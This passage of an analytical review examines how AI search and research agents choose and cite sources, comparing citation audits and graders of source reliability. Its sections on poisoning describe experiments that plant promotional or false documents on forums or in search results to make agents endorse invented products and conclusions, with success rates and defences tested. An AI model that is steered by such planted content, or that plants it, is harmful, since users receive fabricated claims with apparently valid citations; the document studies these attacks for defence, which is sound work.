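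They also describe a trade-off in which models that represent their sources more faithfully choose less suitable ones, and vice versa, but the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic, Google and Perplexity have almost the same suitability failure rate, between 30.5% and 31.4%, although their fidelity failure rates range from 12.9% to 31.9%. The inverse relationship comes from OpenAI and xAI, which have fewer suitability failures and more fidelity failures than the other three. Two providers out of five aren't enough to establish that improving one measure worsens the other, and GPT-5 does better than GPT-5 mini on both.

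Differences in measurement may exaggerate the contrast. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the judge receives the last two sentences before a citation marker, which can include a claim the citation was not meant to support. For Anthropic, the text comes from an API field called "cited_text". Seo and colleagues treat this as part of the model's answer, but in the blood-donation example it matches the blog word for word. If the field generally contains a quotation from the page, Claude's high fidelity is partly due to how it was measured.

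### How firm is the 27%?

Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses. Downloads failed for 67.9% of forum and question-and-answer pages, often because the sites block automated visitors, but for only 19.6% of news pages. Since forums and blogs score badly on medical and legal subjects, the researchers call their suitability failure rates lower bounds. However, the download process also rejected PDFs, many of them official reports or research papers. They note that this makes the suitability failure rate look higher than it is. PDFs account for 16.8% of GPT-5's citations, so its true rate may be lower than 8.0%. We can't tell which effect is larger without reading the missing pages.

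The overall rate also depends on which suitability scores count as failures. A third of all citations score exactly 3. If those also counted as failures, the rate would be about 60%, and if only a score of 1 counted, it would be 5.6%.

The matrix also affects comparisons between subjects. Seo and colleagues report a failure rate of 38.3% for medical, legal and financial pages and 21.1% for all others. But pages on social, shopping, travel or everyday subjects can't fail, because their rows contain no score below 3. Excluding those pages raises the 21.1% rate to about 31%, so most of the gap comes from how the matrix scores them.

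The labels also contain errors. On test samples of 200 pages each, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 83% of publisher types and 83.5% of subjects. If the errors are independent, both labels are right about 69% of the time, although many mistakes would not change whether a page counts as a failure. Some categories are also awkward. For example, the research category excludes preprints (scientific manuscripts posted before peer review), so they have to go under another heading.

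Suitability depends on the type of source, not on whether a particular page is correct. A careful Wikipedia article about a disease gets the same score of 1 as an anonymous forum post. The study gives no evidence that the fitness blog's advice about giving blood is wrong.

The tram example from the earlier sections shows the opposite error. Suppose a company runs the content farm that gives the line's length as 17 km, when it is really 14 km. A company scores 3, which is a pass, in both the technical and travel rows, so the page would pass whichever of the two the judge chose. Fidelity would be 5. If the page appears to inform rather than promote, purpose would also be 5, and the false claim would pass all three tests. CiteTrace has no category for content farms and no measure of truth, so the 27.1% is not an estimate of how often systems cite content farms or how often they repeat false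 claims.

### Audits that check only support

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited chatbots, search products and research agents through their public websites. Each answer was split into statements, and a judge decided whether each source supported each statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement it is cited for.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked whether each cited link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the specific facts in the sentence that cites it. They call the last test "Fact Check", but it compares the sentence only with the cited page, so it doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

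The table sets these audits beside CiteTrace's fidelity score.

| | CiteTrace fidelity | DeepTRACE citation accuracy | Cited but Not Verified, "Fact Check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11,200 from Stack Exchange | 168 debate questions, 135 from experts | 130 from two research benchmarks |
| Systems | Ten models with built-in search | Nine public products, August 2025 | Agents built on 14 models |
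| Text behind a citation | About two sentences | One statement | The cited sentence and uncited ones before it |
| Requirement for a pass | Page contains the claim in some form, or argues the opposite | Page supports the statement | Page supports or agrees with the facts |
| Citations that pass | 55% to 88% | 31% to 79% for the six systems with deep research or GPT-5 search | 39% to 77% for leading commercial models |
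| Score for the source itself | Separate suitability score | None | None |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put the accuracy of research agents at 40% to 80%. OpenAI's agent with GPT-5 scored highest, at 79.1%, while GPT-5 with ordinary web search reached only 31.4%. The lower end of the range is uncertain because Gemini's agent has 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. The judge's decisions on support correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 examples).

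DeepTRACE also counts how many of the listed sources an answer needs to support its statements. This count identifies redundant pages, but not false corroboration, where several apparently independent citations trace back to one original source.

In Onweller and colleagues' tests, at least 94% of the links from leading models worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The pages supported between 38.9% of the facts for GPT-5 mini and 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who glances at a linked page will usually find it on topic, even when it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Some of the failures may come from the scoring rule, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

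Five models appear in both this study and CiteTrace, and their pass rates are 16 to 28 points lower here. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, passes 87% of the time in CiteTrace and 59% in Onweller and colleagues' test. But the order of the five is almost the same. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet lead in both, the two Gemini models follow, and GPT-5 mini comes last. The similar order makes it less likely that Claude's lead in CiteTrace comes only from the API field, but the gap in pass rates shows that a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

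Citation support can also fall when models are allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92%. They suspect that the models mix up facts when combining many pages.

CiteTrace, by contrast, finds that responses with more than 20 citations have fewer fidelity failures than those with at most five (28.2% versus 33.7%) but more suitability failures (31.7% versus 22.4%). This is a comparison of responses from different models, not an experiment, and it counts citations rather than searches. Still, it is a reason for caution about rewards such as DeepRubric's, which favours reports with at least six distinct citations, since the additional sources may be weaker.

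None of the three studies covers models released since mid-2026. Seo and colleagues warn that their rankings could reverse within a quarter, so the percentages describe the tested products at the time of testing.

### Content farms in Anthropic's early agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that uses several Claude agents at once to research a subject. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms over authoritative sources that ranked lower in the search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts and reports that this "helped resolve" the problem.

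The account shows that the problem occurred in a real product, but it gives no figures from before or after the change, so we can't tell how common the problem was or how well the fix worked. It fits the previous section's argument that content farms benefit from their search ranking. The error classification in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar failure, where an agent relies too heavily on an early or prominent source and doesn't resolve conflicts with other sources.

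Anthropic's judge for research outputs scores factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, efficient use of tools and source quality, which means preferring primary sources to weaker secondary ones. Anthropic still presents the content-farm problem as an example of what human testers catch and automated evaluation misses. It doesn't say whether the judge was already scoring source quality when the testers noticed the problem, so the example isn't evidence that scoring source quality fails to catch it.

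Anthropic's testers also judged sources differently from CiteTrace. They counted some personal blogs among the authoritative sources that the agents had wrongly passed over. Under CiteTrace's matrix, an expert's blog on a technical subject scores 2 and fails, while a content farm run by a company scores 3 and passes. Training on that matrix would reward an agent for choosing the content farm over the blog, which is the kind of choice Anthropic's testers complained about.

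In CiteTrace, PDFs make up about 3.5% of the Claude models' citations, compared with 6.7% to 16.8% for the other eight models. That is consistent with what the testers saw, but it doesn't show that the prompt fix failed, because Seo and colleagues used the models through the API with their own neutral prompt, which contained no guidance on source quality.

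## What do agents do with false, planted, machine-written or outdated pages?

Audits such as CiteTrace count weak citations, but they can't show how an agent handles an inaccurate page, because nobody has checked the facts on hundreds of thousands of cited pages. Experiments can show this because the researchers supply the inaccurate page themselves and know the right answer.

The remedy for a misleading page depends on why it is wrong. Suppose again that a page gives the tram line's length as 17 km when it is 14 km. If a journalist mistyped the figure, the operator's own documents would expose the error. If someone planted it on a public forum to influence AI answers, that person can repeat it elsewhere and adapt to filters, so a designer has to consider who can write on the pages an agent reads. If a language model wrote the page, it helps to know where the model got the figure, since model-written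 pages can be right or wrong. If the line was 17 km long until a branch closed, checking the page's date might be enough.

A page can fit more than one of these descriptions, and its text rarely shows which apply. The experiments below on false pages don't measure how often agents adopt honest errors, because language models wrote those pages to be convincing. An honest error such as a misprint has no invented studies to back it up, so agents may adopt such errors at quite different rates.

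### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets about invented laws, companies and events. GPT-5 wrote all 15,476 articles across 77 websites. Each site has a known credibility score, which is low for 43% of sites and high for the rest. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer in at least two of four attempts without searching, which left 587 questions.

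Six OpenAI models then tried each question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with a false article added at the top of the first search results. The articles with the right answer remained available, and the agents could use their search and reading tools for up to 100 rounds.

| | Correct answers, normal search | Correct answers, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
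| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.

One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four independent articles give $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up review and calls the lower figure a common mistake. GPT-4o read only that article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some attempts GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the wrong figure. GPT-5's average number of tool calls barely changed, from 6.45 to 6.61, so the conflict between sources didn't lead it to search more. The prompt included instructions to be skeptical and to compare several sources where possible.

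The drop is large, but these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5 got about a third of the questions wrong even without the extra article, so the benchmark is hard for agents for other reasons too. The human result mainly shows that the questions are solvable. It comes from a small sample in one artificial world, and if the same people answered each question in both conditions, as the protocol suggests, memory may have helped them.

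### False conclusions in research reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested long reports instead of short answers in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. Their framework, MisKnow-Agent, starts from 100 research tasks and invents a false conclusion for each. For one task, it invents a new feature of a real chemistry program that supposedly solves the user's problem and has supposedly been adopted by 92% of research groups. A language model then writes documents that support the conclusion, varying the standing of the invented publisher and the style of the text. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained.

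The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. The judge counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it, not if it just mentioned or refuted it. The judge's decisions matched human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports.

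| Condition | Reports adopting the false conclusion, mean of six open set-ups | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| No false document | 0% | – |
| One false document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Up to three | 61.0% | 54% |
| High-standing publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-standing publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-standing publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Written as a research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Written as a blog | 53.0% | 41% |
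| Written as a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Written as a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| Added to the first search only | 40.5% | – |
| Available from the middle of the research | 44.2% | – |
| Added just before writing | 85.5% | – |

The 0% in the first row is less informative than it looks, because an agent is unlikely to invent the same nonexistent feature by itself. The 85.5% comes from a worst case, in which the documents arrive with the last search results, after the agent has finished looking for evidence. The 54.7% for a single document is a better guide to ordinary use, though that document was also written specifically for the task.

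Agents respond to signs of quality. They adopted fewer false conclusions from low-standing publishers and social media posts, and Gemini was especially unlikely to adopt them from low-standing publishers. But the publishers were invented, and a forger can copy the format of a research paper as easily as that of a blog. Gemini's figures also aren't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers had to supply the documents through its interface for local sources, and it may treat these differently from pages it finds online.

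Search rank had very little effect on the average adoption rate, which was 66.2% with the false documents at the front of a results list and 64.5% with them at the back. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents take a top rank as a sign of strong evidence, but they tested no other position, so their experiment can't separate the effect of rank from that of the article. The two studies also differ in that several articles in the artificial internets state the correct answer, whereas few real web pages would say that an invented software feature doesn't exist.

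Zhu and colleagues also separate finding a false document from believing it:

share of reports adopting the conclusion = share of tasks in which the agent found a false document × share of those in which it adopted the conclusion.

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker found false documents in 72% of tasks and adopted their conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. With Qwen3.5, it found them in 98% of tasks but adopted their conclusion in only 51% of those, or 50% of all tasks. The totals are similar, but better search filtering would probably help more with Intern-S1-Pro, while the Qwen3.5 set-up mainly needs better judgement about what it has read.

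The researchers kept each of these documents only if five models with access to search, including the three that ran the open-source agents, all judged it false. This shows that a model can reject a document when asked about it directly and still adopt its conclusion when writing a report. It doesn't measure how well the models detect falsehoods in general, because the researchers revised or removed any document that a model accepted.

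### Text planted on public pages

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied promotional text planted on sites where anyone can contribute, such as forums and wikis. They tested three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and simulated the page changes so that no false text reached the live web.

When text was planted on a single page, the agents cited that page in 34% to 61% of attempts, and their reports named the promoted product, place or service in 22% to 37%. The paper's abstract gives a citation rate of 38% to 51%, but the results table lists those figures as the rate at which reports named the promoted item once a search had returned the altered page. This distinction matters because an agent can cite a page for something else and ignore the planted text. However, one report called an invented restaurant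 in Austin "highly recommended" and cited the altered page, and a citation-support judge would have found that claim fully supported.

The researchers also simulated an attack on 460 questions about dietary supplements, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist. Moderators of supplement forums on Reddit have described real attempts at such attacks. Commercial agents are exposed to them too, since user-generated sites received 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations. The study didn't measure how often the attacks would succeed against commercial agents, because a full test would have meant publishing false text online, which the researchers considered unethical.

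### Machine-written pages

Many of the false pages in these experiments were machine-written, but machine-written pages can also be true. In *Synthetic Web*, GPT-5 wrote both the true and the false articles, so a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag all 15,476 of them and be no help in finding the right answer.

The transport agency might use a language model to summarize its annual report and correctly give the tram line's length as 14 km, while a person running a content farm types 17 km by hand. Reliability depends on where the figure came from and whether anyone checked it. These questions matter more with machine writing because it lets a publisher produce many fluent pages cheaply, and several of them may repeat a single unchecked figure.

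Sites that readers think of as human-written also contain some machine-written text. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text. A rule against machine-written sources would therefore have to apply to passages rather than whole websites, and it would remove accurate text as well as inaccurate text. Neither *Synthetic Web* nor MisKnow-Agent compares machine-written and human-written pages that make the same claim, so they don't show whether agents prefer one kind.

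### Pages that were once right

An outdated answer can come from an old page or from the model's memory, and only the first is a problem with the source. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, such as football transfers, company figures and drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. They then gave Luna and six open-weight set-ups a fixed list of search results that always included the current page.

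Outdated answers were fairly rare, at 6.4% of answers when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. For sports facts, the open-weight models' rates were much further apart, at 20.2% and 2.1%. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of questions on which models skip reading. Skipping is common, and Luna, with its own search tool, opened no page in 53.6% of the attempts in which it searched.

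When models gave an outdated answer to an open question that asked for a source, 27 of their 33 citations were to pages that contradicted the answer. A citation-support judge that reads the full page would catch these contradictions. But DR Tulu's agent can cite a search excerpt without opening the page, and then the judge gets only the excerpt, which may be old or may omit the newer information.

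The judge doesn't help when the cited page is outdated. Five months after Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, Luna confirmed that Chriss still held the job, citing an old article on PayPal's own website. The article supports the claim, and PayPal is a highly authoritative source on its own leadership.

Even an updated page can produce an outdated answer, because AI providers often work from stored copies. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested Anthropic's fetch tool on about 90 homepages that change often. In 65% of answers the copy was more than an hour old, and in 7% it was more than a week old. OpenAI's system fetched a new version of the researchers' test pages, but about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old content. If a citation-support judge reads the same stored copy as the agent, it will rate a sentence as fully supported even when the live page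 no longer supports it.

Showing dates to a model doesn't guarantee that it will use them. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models passages from current and earlier versions of Wikipedia, each with its last-modified date, and told them to prefer the most recent information. Adding outdated passages to current ones still reduced scores by at least 20%. The models were small or medium-sized, dated from 2024 and answered single questions, so the figure is mostly of historical interest. A newer problem is that agents often fail to look for changes the user hasn't mentioned (*BlindToChange*, 2026). An agent asked for a travel plan, for example, may never check whether the tram timetable has changed.

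### Retracted papers

A retracted paper is an outdated source that its publisher has formally withdrawn, but its text usually remains online and still supports the same claims. News of a retraction also spreads slowly among human authors. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. Of these, 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. An agent that avoids the retracted paper can therefore still pick up its result from a later one.

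MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test of four research tools on questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. Because the questions targeted retracted papers, the counts are weak evidence of how often retracted work turns up in ordinary use.

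Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, came somewhat closer to ordinary use by asking for overviews of a topic. They tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the topics of 15 retracted articles. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace, a tool made for researchers, did so for 8. They also asked each tool to summarize the article and explain its retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the articles. The three tools made for researchers never got all five right, although the strict scoring treated a word like "controversial" as a failure to report the retraction.

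A low count of retracted citations doesn't always mean that a model is cautious. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted articles, Grok 3 did so for 53, and DeepSeek for only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind each question, so DeepSeek may not have found the articles.

Web access can help agents spot retracted papers, at least in famous cases. Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, reports that several web-based deep research products flagged one well-publicized retraction. Models without web access do poorly even on prominent cases. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, and the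 models wrongly said that 82% to 88% had not been retracted. A judge would also need to look up a paper's status, but a judge restricted to the supplied text, like Dr.Credit's, isn't allowed to.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a separate score for this:

retraction score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim).

If the report has no supporting citations, the divisor is 1. A report doesn't lose points for discussing a retraction, as it would under a simple ban on retracted papers. But in a report with 36 supporting citations, one retracted paper only lowers the score to 0.97, even if the main conclusion depends on that paper.

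### What the defences achieved

The only defence Shah and Ozgur tested was the request for skepticism in their prompt. The table shows what other researchers and one company tried. Its last column shows how a citation-support judge would probably rate a report that repeats a page's wrong claim and cites that page. None of the tests in the table used such a judge, so these verdicts are inferred from the formulas in the first section.

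| Problem | Defence | Without it | With it | Likely verdict on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False documents in DeerFlow | Prompt to verify important claims | 60% to 76% of reports adopt the conclusion | 37% to 57% | Full |
| False documents in DeerFlow | Second agent checks the finished report | 60% to 76% | 20% to 58% | Full |
| False documents in DeerFlow | Both | 60% to 76% | 15% to 62% | Full |
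| Planted text in Co-STORM | Block sites where anyone can post | 31% of reports name the target | None from the blocked sites | Full |
| Outdated sports facts, Gemma 4 | Put the current page in the prompt | 14 of 50 outdated claims accepted | 0 of 50 | Usually none from the full page, possibly full from an old excerpt |
| Retracted papers in Consensus | Add retraction data to the search engine | 18 of 21 papers cited | 5 of 21 | Full |

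Zhu and colleagues added a prompt telling the agent to treat a claim as unverified until a primary source or several independent ones confirm it. The second agent searches for evidence on each claim in the finished report, but its searches can return the same false documents. That may be why combining the two defences did not always work better than using one. With Intern-S1-Pro, adoption fell from 76% to 57% with the prompt, 58% with the second agent and 62% with both.

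Blocking a site removes any text planted there, but it doesn't help with pages elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-generated domains in Co-STORM, the reports' average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that this score depends mostly on the model's writing and may miss the loss of useful first-hand experience. They also tried to detect planted text by its fluency and altered reports by comparing them with clean ones, but neither method worked reliably.

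Putting the current page in the prompt is more a diagnostic test than a defence, because a designer who already knew which page was current would have little need for an agent to find it. The test shows that Gemma could use the page once it had the text. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in the prompt, down from 16 without it. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a more practical filter for search results, which sets an age limit for each query and rejects older pages.

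Retraction data gave the clearest improvement in a deployed product, Consensus, although the company may have changed other things between the tests in June and August 2025. The approach depends on someone having already recorded that a paper is unreliable, so it can't catch retractions missing from the databases. It may also miss copies of a paper on other websites.

A citation-support reward gives an agent little reason to learn any of these precautions, and it can penalize a correction. In the chemistry example, a careful report might say that the feature doesn't exist, but the program's manual only suggests this by not mentioning the feature, so the judge might find partial support or none. The agent could avoid the penalty by not discussing the feature, but then a user who has already read the false document would get no warning.

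## Can a grader judge how reliable a source is?

To reward source quality, a designer needs a grader that can measure it. The grader usually can't check whether a page is right, because if it could, the designer would simply reward true claims. It has to infer reliability from signs that tend to go with it, such as the publisher's reputation, a named author or a recent date. Forgers can imitate these signs, and the MisKnow-Agent experiments showed that agents already respond to them.

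A grader can look at the standing of the website, at the page itself, or at the other pages the agent could have cited.

### Links between websites

PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. The score takes little compute, covers most of the web, and can't be raised just by a page describing itself as trustworthy. But it measures prominence rather than reliability. A small city's transport agency may have fewer incoming links than a large content farm, even though the agency is a better source on the city's trams.

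*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well language models can rate the standing of websites, using PageRank as the reference. It used 10,000 domains with PageRank scores from 0 to 9. In the main test, a model rated ten domains, one from each level, and the researchers compared the order of its ratings with the PageRank order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

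Qwen3-32B had the best result, 0.75, when it was given only the domain names and scored them two at a time. Scoring all ten together gave 0.74 and needed far fewer calls. The three 8-billion-parameter models reached between 0.66 and 0.71 in their best formats. All five models tested were small by late 2026 standards, so larger ones may well recognize more sites.

Adding text from the web pages usually made the ratings worse. Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.70 for pairs and from 0.74 to 0.63 for lists, though it hardly changed when the model rated one site at a time. Yao and colleagues suggest that several long texts dilute the model's attention and draw it towards surface features.

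Page text did help Qwen3-32B compare sites with similar PageRank. Given only the names of two sites and asked which was more authoritative, it agreed with PageRank on 99% of pairs that were far apart but only 37% of close pairs, which is worse than chance. With page text, its agreement on close pairs rose to 73%. Two obscure sites probably have similar PageRank, so leaving out page text could be a mistake when an agent has to choose between them.

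A correlation of 0.75 with PageRank is hard to interpret because PageRank is a poor standard of reliability, so even a perfect judge would disagree with it fairly often. In this dataset, social media domains have a higher average PageRank (6.00) than government domains (5.68). The education department of Xinjiang has a PageRank of 2, while Qwen3-32B gave it a 9, and Yao and colleagues consider the model's score more accurate. Some of the data also look wrong, since spotify.com has a score of 0.

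Agreement with PageRank may also just mean that the model recognizes famous names. The same study had models rank films and basketball players by fame, measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on them. The best correlations were 0.90 and 0.89, higher than for websites.

### Filtering by authority

A more useful test is whether choosing sources by authority leads to better answers. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web documents for each, deliberately mixing high and low PageRank. A model scored each document's source from its address alone, kept the documents with the highest-scoring sources, and answered the question from them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

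| Model | All ten documents | Most authoritative one | Most authoritative three | Most relevant three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 | 55.0 |

Filtering by authority raised accuracy for all five models, by 6 to 18 percentage points, while filtering by relevance lowered it for four of them. This fits the argument that pages written to match a query are not necessarily trustworthy.

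The test favours authority, though, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which low-authority sites often give plausible wrong answers, and most of the medical questions probably have an official consensus. Without a filter, the models did little better than guessing. With 120 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. For three of the models, the results with three and with five documents are identical under every filter, which would be surprising if they came from separate runs. The experiment is good evidence that a rough authority score can help a small model on contested health questions, but it provides little evidence about subjects where the expert is a blogger with few incoming links.

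### The publisher's reputation

A language model can also rate publishers without any link data, and unlike a list that people compile by hand, it can rate a site nobody has reviewed. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, include such a rating in a set of measures for research reports. Their code collects the addresses a report cites, reduces each to its root domain (nature.com for an article in *Nature*, for example) and removes duplicates. A judge then rates each domain from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organizations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The report's score is the average rating divided by ten:

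domain score = (sum of the ratings of all distinct domains) ÷ (10 × number of distinct domains).

Suppose the judge gives the transport agency a 9 and the content farm a 2. A report that cites both scores 0.55, even if it cites the content farm for twenty claims and the agency for one, because each domain counts once.

The rating also doesn't depend on the subject, unlike those in CiteTrace's suitability matrix. DREAM gives a forum the same rating for a programming question as for a medical one. Because the judge rates the domain rather than the page, an outdated article on PayPal's website gets the same rating as a current one. An expert's blog and an anonymous one can also get the same rating if they use the same blogging platform.

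Ben Avraham and colleagues applied DREAM to three open research agents and repeated the scoring with different judges. The table shows their results on DeepResearch Bench, with all scores out of 100. Factuality separately measures how well the report's claims match the evidence a grader finds by searching.

| Agent | Domain score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Domain score, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Domain score, Kimi-K2.5 | Factuality, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
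|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 86.3 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 46.0 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 9.4 | 60.7 | 13.3 | 57.6 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 58.6 |

The agent with by far the best domain score has the worst factuality, but the other two agents rarely cite anything. The lowest rating for a domain is 1, so any report with a citation scores at least 10 out of 100, and averages below 10 are only possible if reports without citations count as zero. The domain score therefore mixes the quality of the sources with whether the report cites any, so we can't learn much from this comparison about whether either one makes reports more accurate.

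The same problem may explain why the score for Smolagents jumps from 9 to 61 when DeepSeek is the judge. The language model that rates the domains also has to find the citations, and DeepSeek may have found more of them. Ben Avraham and colleagues describe the differences between judges as minor. The three agents do stay in the same order, but a change this large would matter a lot in a reward. The researchers asked people to check other parts of DREAM, but report no human check of the domain ratings.

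### Checking the claim instead of the publisher

DREAM's factuality measure searches for its own evidence instead of using the report's citations. A language model extracts 30 key claims and writes neutral search queries for each, such as "current inflation rate" instead of a query that contains the claimed figure. It then collects passages for and against each claim. A judge labels each claim supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and the score leaves out the unverifiable ones.

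Ben Avraham and colleagues compared this factuality score with the citation check from DeepResearch Bench in a small controlled test. They collected 15 true claims and 15 false ones on the same topics, each with a page that supports it, and gradually replaced the true claims with the false ones. The citation check stayed near 100% even when every claim was false, because it only tests whether the cited page supports the claim. The factuality score fell roughly in proportion to the share of false claims.

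Most of the false claims were well-known myths, such as a staged Moon landing or a flat Earth, and a language model would probably recognize them without searching. The length of a tram line is harder to check. If a search returns both the agency's page and the content farm, the judge has to decide which is correct, and counting how many pages agree also has problems.

The 30 pages would also have been a useful test of the domain ratings, but Ben Avraham and colleagues report only the other two measures. Reputation would probably separate some pairs, such as the US Geological Survey and a creationist site on whether people lived alongside dinosaurs. It would probably fail on the claim that cracking your knuckles can lead to arthritis, because the page that supports it is on the website of the US National Institutes of Health.

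### What the page shows about itself

A grader that reads the page can use signs of reliability that the domain name doesn't provide. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model, Qwen-Plus, score each cited page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. It gives relevance, accuracy and objectivity each 1.5 times the weight of any other criterion, then scales the total to a maximum of 100.

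The table lists what earns a 5 and the judge's mean error relative to human graders. The last three columns apply the rubric to the tram example. Their scores are plausible guesses, not results from the study, based on the assumption that the judge identifies neither the content farm nor the line's true length.

| Criterion | What earns a 5 | Judge's mean error | Content farm, 17 km | Same page with an author, address and references | Agency report, 14 km |
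|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Answers the question directly and fully | 0.56 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Accuracy | Cites primary sources for its claims | 0.37 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Objectivity | Neutral tone, several viewpoints | 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Freshness | Updated within about a year | 0.91 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Author | Named, with checkable credentials | 0.44 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ownership | Address, phone number, leadership or funding | 0.54 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
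| Domain authority | Government, university, major news or established brand | 0.41 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Layout | No intrusive advertising | 0.46 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Total out of 100 | | | 76.8 | 91.6 | 89.5 |

The original content farm page scores well below the agency's report, as it should. But if the page's owner adds a biography, a postal address and some references, it scores higher than the report, even though its figure is still wrong.

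**Author and ownership.** A named author has a reputation to lose, and a reader who knows who owns a site can look for conflicts of interest. The judge works from the page's text and metadata, so it can check whether the page has an author biography but not whether the author exists. Jin and colleagues report that author scores correlate negatively with a system's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. But the scores in their table, averaged over all question types, give a positive correlation of about 0.4 across the nine systems. With so few systems, neither result is reliable.

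**Date.** Freshness is useful when the facts change, as with a chief executive or a timetable. SourceBench's judge looks first for the date of the last update, so a page from 2012 that was updated in 2025 gets a 5. But a publisher can change that date without checking anything else. An old page can also be right about facts that may not change for decades, such as the length of a tram line. In SourceBench, the pages cited for fact-checking questions had the lowest freshness scores but the highest scores for accuracy and authority.

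**References.** A page that cites primary sources lets readers trace its claims. The accuracy criterion gives a 5 to claims backed by primary sources, a 3 to plausible claims without evidence, and a 1 to demonstrably false claims. But the judge can recognize false claims only from its own knowledge or from contradictions on the page. The false article in *Synthetic Web* cited a made-up review, and a judge that didn't follow the reference might have counted the citation in the article's favour.

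SourceBench automatically gives .gov and .edu domains the top authority score, but a university's website may host personal pages, and public agencies in many countries use other domain endings. Heavy advertising is common on content farms, but many respectable publications also use it to fund their journalism. In one of the examples used to teach the judge to score layout, a page from *PC Magazine* gets a 2.

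### How far to trust SourceBench's scores

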